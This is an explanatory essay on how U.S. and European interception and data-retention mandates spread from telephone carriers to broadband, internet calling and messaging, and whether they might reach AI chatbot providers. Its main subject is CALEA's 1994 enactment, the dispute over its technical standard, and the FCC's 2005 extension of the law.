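# How interception and data retention mandates spread from telephone companies to new technologies, and whether they will reach AI providers

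## What the law can require of a communications company

Interception mandates require communications companies to help the state capture communications in real time under legal authority such as a court order, a practice called lawful interception. Data retention mandates require companies to store records about their users for a set period so that investigators can request them later. Governments first imposed interception duties on telephone companies. They have since tried, with uneven success, to extend interception and retention duties to mobile networks, broadband, internet calls, messaging apps and cloud services. AI providers, which run AI models such as chatbots as a service for others, are the newest candidates for these duties.

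A legal duty may take a clerk ten minutes to meet, or it may require a company to build its whole network so that it can copy any customer's traffic on demand.

### Content and metadata, live and stored

Suppose police are investigating someone for selling drugs. One evening the suspect telephones a supplier, sends a message through an app with end-to-end encryption (only the users' devices hold the keys, not the provider), and asks a chatbot about customs checks. Each of these has content, which is what the suspect said or wrote, and metadata, which records who communicated, when, where, for how long and from which address.

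Legislators decide where to draw the line between content and metadata, and in the United States they have moved it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for wiretap law, "contents" covers any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Until Congress narrowed the definition in 1986, it also covered the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication. Since then, the fact that two people spoke has had weaker protection than their conversation. Metadata can still reveal a great deal. Mildebrath and González Vidal's *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, written for the European Parliament, explains that police use internet addresses, traffic records and location data to identify suspects and reconstruct crimes. The EU's Court of Justice limits the retention of traffic and location data because they can reveal sensitive information.

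The level of proof American law requires also depends on whether police want live or stored data. The words of a phone call exist only while the two people talk, so police need a live tap to catch them, but a chatbot question may sit on a server for weeks, and police can ask for it later. In the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets the rules for stored data, and *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* sets those for live content.

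| What investigators want | What they need | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored subscriber details (name, address, session times, network address, means of payment) | Subpoena | No judge has to approve it in advance |
| Other stored metadata | Court order | Specific facts that make the records' relevance to a current criminal investigation reasonable to believe |
| Stored content up to 180 days old | Warrant | Probable cause |
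| Live metadata | "Pen register" or "trap and trace" order | Relevance to a current investigation |
| Live content | Wiretap order, for 30 days at a time | Probable cause of a listed crime, and that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous |

The statute's text lets police obtain content older than 180 days with less than a warrant, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for email. For wiretaps, a senior official must also approve each federal application before it goes to a judge, as Parsky told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Justice Department in *Electronic Surveillance in the Digital Age* (2004). Federal courts rejected none of these applications in 2003. Parsky credited the department's care, but the figure is equally consistent with judges who seldom refuse.

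### How a tap works

On an old telephone line, a pair of wires ran from the subscriber's home to the local exchange. A technician could connect a second line there and run it to a room where officers listened. Because the wiring itself gave police access, they needed little help from the company, according to *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the U.S. House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that became the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). CALEA required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap.

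Call forwarding made tapping a suspect's own wires unreliable, because a forwarded call may never travel down them. In a modern network the tap sits in the switch, the computer that connects calls. A carrier employee enters the target's number, and the switch then sends the police a copy of the audio and the dialling data. CALEA requires a carrier employee to activate the tap, so police cannot turn it on from outside.

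An internet provider can't intercept a customer by tapping a single wire, since its routers carry packets from thousands of customers over the same links. *Architecture for Lawful Intercept* (Baker et al., 2004) describes a design from the equipment maker Cisco, and a diagram in the 2003 draft by Baker et al. shows the steps. Staff first enter the legal authorisation in an administration system. That system instructs a "mediation device", which sends requests to two places in the network: one that can supply the customer's metadata, and one that the customer's packets pass through. The second copies the packets without stopping the originals. The mediation device then forwards metadata and content to the police as separate streams, because some orders cover only metadata. If the provider encrypted the traffic and has access to the keys, it should decrypt the copy before delivery.

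Such a tap would yield little from two of the suspect's three communications. The router can copy the encrypted message only in scrambled form. The link between the suspect's browser and the chatbot is normally encrypted too, so the internet provider can show little more than that the suspect connected to an AI company at 9.14 in the evening. The AI provider's servers have to process the question in readable form to answer it, so police who want the question have to go to the AI provider.

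### Six duties, from lightest to heaviest

A disclosure duty requires a company to hand over data it already holds when police serve a valid warrant, order or subpoena. It is the lightest duty because the company doesn't have to build or keep anything. The telephone company supplies a record of the call, but not the conversation, which it never stored. The app's provider supplies whatever account details it has. The AI provider can supply the question itself if it has kept the chat, as many do. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* extends the duty to everything in a provider's possession, custody or control, whether inside or outside the country.

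Police often learn of a suspect before they have the proof for a warrant, and the company may delete the data in the meantime. A preservation order requires the company to keep specified existing data for one case. In the United States, a request from a government agency is enough to bind the provider for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. Many European countries have a similar power, which they call a quick freeze. Mildebrath and González Vidal found periods ranging from 30 days in Slovenia, which can be extended once to 60, to 12 months in Austria. A preservation order cannot recover chats that an AI provider has already deleted.

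An assistance order requires a company to help with one investigation using what it has or can reasonably do. Prosecutors can have one included in any American wiretap order. The provider, or any "landlord, custodian or other person", must supply the "information, facilities, and technical assistance" that the tap needs, and can claim reasonable expenses. The telephone company connects the tap. The messaging company must cooperate too, though it can deliver only scrambled text. An AI provider might copy new questions from the suspect's account as they arrive, if its systems allow that. The hard case is a company whose systems do not allow a tap. The House Judiciary Committee noted in 1994 that no court had decided whether companies must design their systems so as not to impede one.

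Under a reporting duty, a company must tell the authorities about certain users or content without waiting for a demand. The main American example, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) in the U.S. Code, covers the sexual exploitation of children. A provider that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence must report it as soon as reasonably possible, and the *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) requires the provider to keep the material in the report for a year. Companies do not have to search for such offences, according to PolicyRisk, which publishes plain-language summaries of the statute. The drug suspect would not trigger a report. If the suspect had been seeking abuse images, the telephone company would have heard nothing and the app's provider could not have read the message. The AI provider would be the most likely of the three to gain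 actual knowledge and have to report, because its systems handle readable text and may screen it.

A retention mandate requires companies to keep specified data about all or many users for a set time, including users whom nobody suspects. Spain and Poland require 12 months' retention of specified subscriber, traffic and location data, while in Italy the period for investigations of organised crime and terrorism is in practice six years. European mandates of this type cover metadata, so an Italian telephone company could confirm that someone made a call years before coming under suspicion, but could not play it back.

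Retention rules written for telephone companies fit messaging apps badly. Signal uses a technique called "sealed sender", which keeps the company from learning who sent a message, so it has no record of the sender to retain. European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group, argues that a duty to keep one would be comparable to a backdoor. Such a duty would in effect be an order to redesign the app. Applied to a chatbot, the same kind of rule would preserve the account and the time of a question but not the question itself, which is the evidence police want.

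A capability mandate is a duty to build and maintain systems that make interception or data delivery possible before any order arrives. It is the heaviest of the six because a company must pay engineers to prepare for orders that may never come. CALEA's central section, *Assistance capability requirements* in the U.S. Code, requires telephone carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to police at another site without the subscriber noticing. This makes the suspect's phone call easy to tap, but the requirement doesn't cover the message or the chatbot question, because CALEA exempts information services, meaning services for storing, processing or retrieving information. Even a covered carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the means to undo it.

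### Authority and capability

To read a suspect's communications, police need both authority, the legal power to obtain them on a given level of proof, and capability, the company's practical ability to deliver them. If a company cannot decrypt a suspect's messages, police with a valid wiretap order will still receive only scrambled text. A telephone company can copy any customer's calls at its switch, but an employee who did so without legal authority would be committing a crime.

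A capability mandate does not change the government's legal authority to intercept communications. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that wiretap powers already extended to "voice, data, fax, E-mail and any other form of electronic communication" and that CALEA "will not expand that authority." Parsky told Congress the same ten years later. The bill's drafting history supports them. The committee's version required carriers to enable the government to intercept, and the enacted text added that this must be "pursuant to a court order or other lawful authorization". Investigators must therefore meet every test in the table above, even when the carrier is fully able to carry out the interception.

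The FBI's director, Freeh (1995), went further and wrote that the law "neither expands authority nor ability". Whether it expanded ability depends on the comparison. CALEA kept police ability roughly as it had been in the years of copper wire, when police could tap almost any line. But companies were about to deploy features that police could not tap, so the law gave police much more ability than they would have had without it. Critics of capability mandates can accept that the law did not expand authority and still object, because difficulty and expense had also limited surveillance. A mandate removes that limit for every customer's line in order to serve orders against a few.

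### Why the definition of the covered company decides most disputes

Each duty applies to a different class of company. A wiretap assistance order can bind any "other person". The disclosure rules for stored data apply to providers of an "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive communications, or of a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for customers. CALEA, which requires companies to design their systems for tapping, applies to "telecommunications carriers". Police may therefore be able to obtain a chatbot question with a warrant even if CALEA does not cover the chatbot's provider. The House Judiciary Committee described the online services of 1994, such as Prodigy and America Online, as being in this position. Police could tap them with a court order and their owners had to cooperate, but nobody had to design them for tapping.

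CALEA requires any company that meets its definition of a telecommunications carrier to build interception capability into its systems, and the company can argue only about cost, timing and method. Companies outside the definition have no such duty, so police agencies and companies fight hard over its wording. Earlier drafts of CALEA had covered all providers of electronic communications services, which the committee said "meant every business and institution in the country". The committee rejected that scope as impractical and beyond any need of law enforcement, and narrowed the definition to keep the rest of the economy out.

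Definitions can nonetheless expand in three ways. The first is reinterpretation by a regulator. CALEA's substantial replacement provision, in the U.S. Code (2020), lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, cover a service that replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service if it finds this to be in the public interest. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) extended CALEA to broadband companies that run their own networks and to interconnected internet calling, meaning internet voice service that can exchange calls with ordinary telephone numbers. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009). Congress never voted on the extension. Parsky had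 assured the House subcommittee in 2004 that the Justice Department was not seeking to expand CALEA, which "only Congress is empowered to do", and was merely asking the FCC to interpret it, but the distinction made little apparent difference to companies that had not been covered before.

A legislature can also extend a duty by amending the law. The duty to assist with wiretaps originally applied to a "communication common carrier", in practice the telephone company. In 1986 Congress replaced that phrase with "provider of wire or electronic communication service", which extended the duty to email companies. Amendment is the slowest and most public route, and opponents can vote it down.

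The last way a law can reach a new technology is through wording that was broad enough from the start. In 1986, Congress defined "electronic communication" as any transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" over a wire, radio or similar system, with a few exceptions such as tone-only pagers. On a plain reading, that includes a question typed to a chatbot. Wording this broad can cover a new product without a new rule or vote, so a company may first learn that the law applies to it when it receives an order.

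## Wiretap-ready telephone networks in the United States, 1968 to 2002

In 1968 an American telephone company could refuse to help police with a wiretap. That year's wiretap statute made private wiretapping a crime and let police tap with a court order when investigating listed serious crimes, but it did not mention any duty on telephone companies to help. Soon after it took effect, the FBI asked a local company for the leased lines and connections it needed for an authorised tap, and the company refused. In 1970 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that judges could not compel a company to help unless Congress gave them that power. Congress did so two months later, with little debate, by adding a clause on assistance orders, according to the House Judiciary Committee. By 1994 telephone companies also had a duty to build networks that police could tap.

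### The limits of compelled help

The 1970 clause covered taps on conversations but not pen registers, which record only the numbers dialled from a telephone.

In March 1976 a federal judge in New York found probable cause to believe that a gambling ring was using two telephones on East 14th Street. The judge authorised the FBI to attach pen registers and ordered the New York Telephone Company to help. The company told agents which pairs of wires served the two telephones, but refused to lease them a spare line that would have let them run the devices out of sight. It advised them to string their own cable from the suspects' apartment. Agents canvassed the neighbourhood for four days and found nowhere to do this without alerting the suspects. An appeals court sided with the company because it feared setting a precedent for courts to "impress unwilling aid on private third parties".

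The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The majority relied on the All Writs Act, a law with roots in 1789 that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The majority held that courts could use the act to compel help from a third party that had done nothing wrong, but could not impose unreasonable burdens.

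The majority weighed how close the company was to the crime, how much the order demanded and whether the FBI had any other way to carry out the surveillance. The suspects were using the company's own lines, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. It already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud. The order required little effort, and the FBI had to pay the company's usual rates. The surveillance could not have happened without the leased line. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that federal courts have limited powers and should be most careful not to exceed them when they authorise secret surveillance.

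The case was easy because New York Telephone had the line and only had to connect it. The decision gives much less guidance about a company that would have to write new software, as the government asked Apple to do under the same Act in 2016.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 set statutory rules for pen registers. The judge in the gambling case had found probable cause, but under the 1986 Act an officer need only certify that the numbers are relevant to a current investigation. The Supreme Court had made this lower standard possible in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which held that the Constitution does not protect dialled numbers because callers give them to the telephone company. More broadly, the Act extended the privacy protections and wiretap powers of 1968 to email, mobile phones and pagers, but it still did not require any company to change its network.

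### Why taps began to fail

While one local monopoly ran the telephone lines in each area, police and the company could settle technical problems case by case. The break-up of the Bell System in 1984 brought in many more companies. Police could also no longer rely on tapping a single wire, because new fibre-optic cables and digital lines carried hundreds of conversations in one stream of bits. Agents who tapped such a cable might have had to capture everyone's traffic to extract one call. The computer scientist Denning (1993) pointed out that the switch could isolate a call more precisely because it already has to separate conversations to route them, but only the phone company had access to the switch.

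Because a mobile phone had no wire to clip onto, police had to tap it at the mobile company's switch, which could handle only a limited number of taps at once. New calling features also made ordinary lines harder to monitor. If a suspect used speed dialling, a pen register on the line might record a single digit instead of a telephone number.

The FBI spent more than two years asking companies to solve these problems voluntarily before it decided it needed a law. The first draft became public in March 1992. It would have let the FCC raise telephone rates to cover the cost, according to an Associated Press report that the hacker magazine Phrack reproduced. The September version left open who would pay. It covered every provider of electronic communications services and every operator of a private branch exchange, the switchboard that connects telephones inside an office.

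Senator Leahy (1992), in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, promised to work with the FBI but said he had no intention of "forcing American businesses to make their computer systems vulnerable". He also put into the Senate's record an analysis by a coalition of civil liberties groups, telephone companies and computer companies, including the American Civil Liberties Union, AT&T and IBM. The coalition accepted that companies should cooperate with wiretaps but objected that the proposal would apply to email systems, university networks, hobbyists' bulletin boards and the equipment that communicates with aircraft. It argued that existing law applied to communications networks as they were, so the FBI was wrong to describe the proposal as preserving the status quo.

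The coalition also thought the cost was out of proportion to the need. State and federal courts authorised 856 wiretaps in 1991, about one for every 160,000 of the country's more than 138 million telephone lines. The coalition argued that it would be cheaper to pay for equipment only on the few lines that police needed to tap. Denning replied that the number of wiretaps is a poor measure of their value, because the law already makes a wiretap a last resort. By the time she wrote, state and federal taps between 1982 and 1991 had led to 19,259 convictions, although that total doesn't show how many of the cases police would have solved without them.

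The coalition also warned that criminals might find and exploit the "back doors" that companies built for the FBI. Denning answered that the line to the police would only carry data out of the switch, so nobody could use it to get in, and that only the company's staff could start a tap. She took more seriously the risk that an intruder who had already broken into a switch would use the interception software to eavesdrop. She argued that companies had to keep intruders out of their switches anyway. That is true, but interception software still makes a successful break-in more damaging.

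The General Services Administration, the largest federal buyer of telecommunications equipment, also strongly opposed the proposal, according to EPIC's *GSA Memos Reveal that FBI Wiretap Plan was Opposed* (1993). Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an advocacy group, sued for the FBI's records on why it needed the law. The FBI had first denied having such records, then admitted that it did. Congress ran out of time in 1992, and nobody introduced the bill that year.

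The coalition had claimed that there had been few actual problems with wiretaps and that none came from the design of equipment. In March 1994 Freeh, the FBI's director, told Congress that an informal survey of police agencies had found 91 cases in which technology had prevented them from fully carrying out an authorised tap or pen register. When critics still doubted the problem, the FBI went back to the agencies and returned in April with 183 cases. The House Judiciary Committee published a summary:

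| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mobile company had too few ports for taps | 54 |
| Police could not capture dialled digits at the same time as the audio | 33 |
| Speed dialling, voice dialling or call waiting | 20 |
| Voice mail | 12 |
| Call forwarding | 10 |
| Mobile company could not intercept long-distance calls | 4 |
| Company could not isolate one user on a group of lines that outsiders can dial directly | 4 |
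| Company could not isolate one user of a digital office service | 4 |
| Other | 42 |

The figures partly support each side. The largest category was a shortage of ports, which a mobile company could fix by buying more equipment, and few of the cases depended on digital transmission. But 129 of the 183 cases had causes other than a port shortage, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition's claim that design had caused none. The survey was informal, and outsiders could not check the details because the FBI gave them to Congress in confidence.

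The telephone industry's own testimony did more to settle whether new technology was hindering wiretaps. In August 1994 Leahy asked Roy Neel, the telephone companies' chief spokesman, whether police would soon lose much of their ability to carry out wiretaps. "In a number of cases with new enhanced services, that is probably true," Neel answered. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had criticised the FBI in 1992 for failing to define what it needed, but by 1994 the office had also confirmed that the technical obstacles were real.

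### The bargain in CALEA

On 9 August 1994, Representatives Edwards and Hyde introduced the bill that became CALEA. It became law on 25 October, after its drafters had changed much of what the FBI asked for in 1992.

| Question | FBI's draft, September 1992 | CALEA, October 1994 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must companies be able to do? | Deliver a target's communications in real time to a distant government site, undetected | Much the same | FBI |
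| Which companies? | All providers of electronic communications services, and operators of office switchboards | Telecommunications carriers | Online services, other businesses and civil liberties groups |
| How long do they have? | 18 months for the public network, three years for office switchboards | Four years, with extensions of up to two years | Carriers |
| Who settles the technical details? | No standards process; the Attorney General could grant exemptions | Industry bodies, subject to review by the FCC | Carriers and manufacturers |
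| Who pays? | Left open | The government, for equipment in place by 1 January 1995 | Carriers |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $10,000 a day | Up to $10,000 a day, but only after a court order to comply | The FBI kept the fine and carriers gained the condition |

CALEA requires a carrier to have four capabilities. It must be able to isolate a target's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen. It must be able to do the same for "call-identifying information", meaning metadata that identifies a communication's origin, direction, destination or termination, if that information is reasonably available. It must be able to deliver both in a form that police can send over their own lines to another site. And it must be able to do all this without alerting the target or exposing other people's communications.

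The House Judiciary Committee called the requirements the FBI had won "both a floor and a ceiling", because Freeh had testified that police would get no more and no less access than they had in the past. Privacy groups won a rule that a carrier may not disclose a subscriber's physical location to police who have only a pen register order, except so far as the telephone number reveals it.

**The definition of a telecommunications carrier.** CALEA applies to companies that transmit or switch communications as a "common carrier for hire", meaning they sell the service to the public. Local telephone companies and mobile companies meet this test, as do cable operators and electric utilities that sell telecommunications to the public. Office switchboards, private networks and equipment that only connects one carrier to another do not. The committee reasoned that private banking networks, for example,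 had caused police no trouble, since banking laws already gave them access to the financial records. It accepted that when a suspect works behind an office switchboard, the carrier may be unable to separate that person's calls from those of colleagues. The substantial replacement provision left the FBI a way to seek a wider definition later, which it first did in 2004.

**The information service exemption.** Online services and software companies gained the most from this exemption in CALEA. It applies to companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", so it depends on the activity, not the type of company. For example, a telephone company that offers voice mail must be able to intercept a call on its way to the mailbox, but CALEA does not cover the stored message.

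The Act exempts electronic messaging, which it defines as software that lets people share data, images, sound or writing between computing devices that they control. The committee gave Lotus Notes and Microsoft Exchange as examples, and wrote that it wanted the exemption to cover future software too. The Act also leaves out internet providers. The committee expected that police would most likely intercept internet traffic at the carrier that connected the customer to the public telephone network. That was reasonable in 1994, when most people at home reached the internet by making a telephone call.

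CALEA does not let police require a particular design or prohibit a new feature. The original versions of the bill would have barred any service that police could not tap. Under CALEA, a court can order a carrier to comply only if police have no other reasonable way to intercept the communications and the carrier could reasonably comply using available technology. If either condition fails, the carrier may go on selling the service. The committee also warned police not to expect "one-stop shopping". If a carrier sends a suspect's call to a second carrier, the first need only make sure that police can identify the second.

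CALEA's encryption clause requires a carrier to decrypt only what it encrypted itself and can still decrypt. The committee explained that a carrier may therefore sell encryption to which it keeps no key. Two years earlier, Leahy had said that the government wanted "trap doors" in all encryption technology that suspects might use, but CALEA did not require any. The clause was a complete victory for computer companies and civil liberties groups. The Act also left alone the Clipper Chip, a government plan of the time for encryption hardware whose keys federal agencies would hold.

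**Industry standards as a safe harbour.** A carrier complies with CALEA if it follows a published technical standard adopted by an industry body, which lets the carriers write the first version. The Attorney General must consult these bodies but has no vote in them. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient, including a law enforcement agency or a privacy group, can ask the FCC to replace it.

Congress authorised $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, which the Attorney General could use to pay carriers to modify equipment in place by 1 January 1995. If the government does not pay for a particular switch, the law treats that switch as compliant until the carrier replaces or significantly upgrades it. Carriers pay for later equipment themselves, so the cost of wiretap capability shifts to them as they replace old equipment. If the FCC finds that a carrier could not reasonably achieve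 compliance, the government must cover the extra cost or excuse the carrier. The FBI, the telephone companies' association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had all accepted in principle a compromise on these costs.

Privacy groups also gained changes outside the capability mandate. Before CALEA, an investigator could obtain a log of someone's email correspondents with a subpoena that no judge had reviewed. The Act required a court order for these logs and extended the wiretap statute's protection to cordless phones, whose radio signals Congress had left unprotected in 1986.

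European governments were drawing up a similar list of requirements. On 17 January 1995 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted a resolution on lawful interception. It called for network operators to deliver communications and call data in real time to a distant monitoring site. It went further than CALEA on mobile phones by calling for the most accurate location known to the network. The resolution did not bind any company, and each member state had to decide whether to write the requirements into its own law or licences. The Council did not publish it until November 1996, so the public had no part in negotiations like those over CALEA in Washington.

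### The fight over the technical standard

CALEA describes its four required capabilities in less than a page, which was too little detail for engineers, who needed to know exactly which signals a switch had to send to the police. The FBI expected industry and police to agree on a standard within a year, but by March 1997 they were 16 months late (Figliola 2008, *Digital Surveillance*). In December 1997 the Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents equipment manufacturers, adopted its own standard, J-STD-025 (the "J-standard"), over the objections of the police.

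Both sides appealed to the FCC. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted two items removed. One required mobile carriers to report which antenna tower a phone was using at the start and end of each call. The other required carriers to supply "packet-mode data", meaning communications that the network breaks into small packets, each with a header showing its destination. The group argued that police with only a pen register order would receive the packets' content along with the headers.

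The FBI thought the standard too weak and asked for nine more capabilities, which the industry named the "punch list". The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept the whole J-standard and added six of the nine. One let police hear the other people on a suspect's conference call even while they were on hold. Another supplied timing information, so that police could match the metadata to the audio. Nobody challenged these two in court, but the telephone industry and privacy groups challenged the other four:

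- **Dialled digits:** every digit a suspect presses after a call connects.
- **Conference calls:** a signal each time someone joins a call, leaves it or goes on hold.
- **Calling features:** a signal when the suspect uses a feature such as call forwarding or call waiting.
- **Network signals:** busy tones, message alerts and other signals that the network sends to the suspect's phone.

In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the D.C. Circuit struck down all four and upheld the antenna and packet requirements. The industry had argued that "call-identifying information" meant only telephone numbers. The court disagreed, because Congress had written "telephone number" elsewhere in CALEA when it meant that, and had included "signaling" as well as "dialing" information in the definition. But the court did not find the wider reading obvious either, so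 it examined the FCC's justification for each item.

The FCC had stretched the words of the statute without explaining why. For example, it had counted a call-waiting tone as the "origin" of a communication and a busy signal as a "termination". CALEA let industry write the standard first, and the FCC could change it only by showing that it was deficient. The court found that the FCC had not identified any deficiency in the industry's definitions.

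The FCC's cost analysis was no better. CALEA requires the FCC to use cost-effective methods and to minimise the effect on residential telephone bills. The FCC estimated that the core standard would cost $916 million and that the punch list would add $414 million, or 45 per cent. It called the extra cost of each item "not so exorbitant" as to rule it out. When the judges asked where it would draw the line, its lawyer replied only that this was "a line-drawing exercise".

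The court objected most strongly to the rule on dialled digits. Some digits that people press during a call are telephone numbers, as when they use a calling card. Others are bank account numbers, voicemail passwords, prescription numbers or messages to a pager, which are content. The FCC had admitted that carriers could not tell the two apart, yet it required them to be able to supply every digit to police who held only a pen register order. Its lawyer told the judges that it had dealt with privacy through "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The court replied that neither could "substitute for reasoned decisionmaking".

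The antenna requirement survived because the FCC had given reasons for it. A landline number usually corresponds to an address, so police had always been able to learn roughly where a call came from, and the location of the nearest tower was the mobile equivalent. The FCC had also refused a New York police request for a system to track a phone's precise position throughout a call, and it accepted that police need more than a pen register order to get the tower's location.

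The court let the packet requirement stand while the industry studied, at the FCC's request, how to separate headers from content. But the judges corrected the FCC on one important point, saying that a pen register order still entitles police only to metadata, even when the carrier can deliver whole packets.

The court had faulted the FCC's explanation but had not held that the four capabilities were outside what CALEA allowed the FCC to require. In April 2002 the FCC (2002) found that CALEA authorised all four and again required carriers to provide them. The original deadline of October 1998 had moved to June 2002, but carriers still had to build everything the FCC had ordered in 1999.

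In 1992 the FBI estimated that development would cost at most $300 million. By 2004, Figliola reports, its estimate for full compliance was between $500 million and $1 billion, and the industry's was $1.3 billion. The Justice Department's inspector general thought that nobody could determine the true cost with any precision.

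## The extension to broadband and internet calls, 2004 to 2007

While carriers were still building the capabilities the FCC had ordered in 1999, their customers were moving to services that CALEA did not clearly cover. Dial-up internet access ran over telephone calls, which police could tap. By 2004 millions of Americans had broadband over cable or upgraded telephone lines, and companies such as Vonage sold telephone service over those connections. In 2005 the FCC brought broadband and such internet calling services under CALEA through the substantial replacement provision, which it had never used before.

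### The petition and the first proposal

On 10 March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned the FCC to rule that CALEA covered broadband access and internet calls. They wrote that companies were launching services with little or no ability to carry out taps, and that police were losing suspects' communications as a result. Some companies had told the FCC and the FBI that CALEA did not apply to them.

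The agencies relied heavily on the growth of the new services and were careless with the figures. They wrote that roughly 50 million homes had broadband, but the survey they cited in a footnote had counted 49.5 million people with broadband at home. The FCC had counted only 23.5 million high-speed lines in June 2003, including business lines. Internet calling was far smaller. Vonage, the largest provider outside the cable industry, had just over 100,000 lines.

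The agencies also asked the FCC to presume that CALEA covered any future service that competed directly with a covered one. A company that thought itself exempt would have to ask the FCC for a ruling. Opponents called this a government veto over new products. In its August 2004 proposal, the FCC tentatively sided with them on this point, because CALEA does not let police block a new service.

The FCC also declined to issue the immediate ruling the agencies had requested, and asked for public comment first. But it tentatively agreed that CALEA covered broadband companies with their own networks and "managed" internet calling, in which the company sets up and directs each call. This meant departing from two of its earlier statements. It had once expected the definitions in CALEA and in the Communications Act, the main American telecommunications statute, to give the same result "in virtually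 all cases", and it had said that a company using its own lines only to distribute an information service would not come under CALEA. The FCC now explained that it had made the second statement without considering the substantial replacement provision.

Michael Copps, one of the five commissioners, voted to go ahead with the proposal but criticized its reasoning in his *Separate Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps, Concurring*. He wanted police to have the access they needed, but thought the proposal would "stretch the statutory fabric to the point of tear" and might not survive in court.

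### How the FCC read the provision

The commissioners adopted the final order on 5 August 2005. The substantial replacement provision sets three conditions, and the FCC read all of them broadly. The company must provide switching or transmission, its service must be "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", and covering the company must be in the public interest.

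Some companies argued that "switching" should keep its 1994 meaning, when a switch joined two telephone lines into a circuit for the length of a call. The FCC replied that the provision could then never reach advanced digital services, although Congress had passed CALEA to deal with new technology. It said switches included routers, "softswitches" (the servers that set up internet calls) and other equipment that supplies "addressing and intelligence functions". An internet calling company could therefore qualify even if it owned no lines.

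The most important dispute was over the phrase "substantial portion". Several internet companies argued that a service had to replace local telephone service for a large share of the public, or across a whole state, before the FCC could cover it. The FCC looked instead at what the service did for an individual subscriber. In 1994 the local telephone network carried calls between neighbours and connected people to other services, including long-distance calling and the internet. In its view, a new service that took over a significant part of either function for a subscriber had replaced a substantial portion of that subscriber's telephone service.

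The grammar favours the FCC, since "substantial portion" in the statute describes the telephone service and not the public. The legislative history is less helpful to the FCC, because the House Judiciary Committee used the phrase "substantial portion of the public" when it explained the provision in 1994. The FCC acknowledged this in 2004 but preferred the enacted words. It also had a practical reason for its reading, since waiting until a service was popular would force the company to rebuild a finished network at much greater cost.

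Between the proposal and the final order, the FCC changed its test from "any portion" of a subscriber's telephone functions to "any significant part". The new test answered some of Copps's criticism but still set no minimum number of customers, so a service with very few customers could qualify. This is one reason the provision matters for later products such as chatbots.

To assess the public interest, the FCC considered the factors the House committee had listed: competition, new technology, and public safety and national security. It reasoned that the order would not distort competition because it covered every broadband company with its own network. It found no harm to new technology because companies had kept building broadband networks in the year after the proposal. It gave great weight to the needs of the police, adding that criminals would otherwise move to less regulated networks.

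The evidence on technology was thin because companies had not yet had to comply. The other two factors would support almost any extension, since a regulator can usually treat rivals alike and interception helps police. Applied this way, the public interest condition restrains the FCC very little.

### One service under two statutes

The information service exemption was a harder problem, because the Communications Act defines an information service in almost the same words as CALEA, and in 2002 the FCC had decided that cable internet access was an information service under that Act. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in June 2005, in a case involving the internet provider Brand X. On 23 September 2005 the FCC released an order that classified broadband over telephone lines the same way. On the same day it released the CALEA order, which treated companies selling either kind of broadband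 as telecommunications carriers.

The FCC had a policy reason for wanting both results. Under the Communications Act, an information service is exempt from the common-carrier rules that bind telephone companies. The *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* says that new services should be "free of economic regulation" but that police must be able to intercept them.

The legal defence began with a difference between the two statutes. Under the Communications Act, the FCC classified each service as either a telecommunications service or an information service. If a company sold transmission and data processing as a single product, the whole product was an information service. CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so the FCC concluded that one product could be partly exempt and partly covered.

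CALEA also defines an information service as one that lets people store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". This phrase could mean that the connection is part of the information service, or only that customers use the connection to reach it. The FCC had chosen the first meaning under the Communications Act, but it decided that CALEA left it free to choose the second.

The FCC also made an argument that did not depend on this phrase. If CALEA exempted everything the Communications Act classed as an information service, the substantial replacement provision would bring some companies under CALEA and the exemption would take the same companies out. The FCC called this an "irreconcilable tension" and read the exemption narrowly to give the provision an effect.

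The committee's 1994 report supported both sides. It stated that internet service providers "are not subject to CALEA", which appears to rule out the order. But it also stated that CALEA covers the transmission of an email and exempts only its storage. The FCC reconciled these passages by pointing to the way people went online in 1994. A telephone company carried the customer's call, and a separate internet provider supplied email and web pages. CALEA covered the telephone company, so police could tap the connection even though the internet provider was exempt. A broadband company does both jobs. If the exemption for email and web pages also covered its connection, no company would have to make that line tappable. This is the FCC's best argument, but it is stronger evidence that Congress failed to foresee broadband than that Congress authorised the FCC to fill the gap.

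### What the order covered and what it left out

The FCC dropped the category of "managed" internet calling services because comments on its proposal had convinced it that the distinction was unworkable. Even the Justice Department was open to drawing the line differently. The order instead covered interconnected services, which carry live two-way voice, require a broadband connection and internet-compatible equipment, and let users both call ordinary telephone numbers and receive calls from them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2005) pointed out that merely offering the capability to exchange calls with ordinary numbers was enough for a service to be covered.

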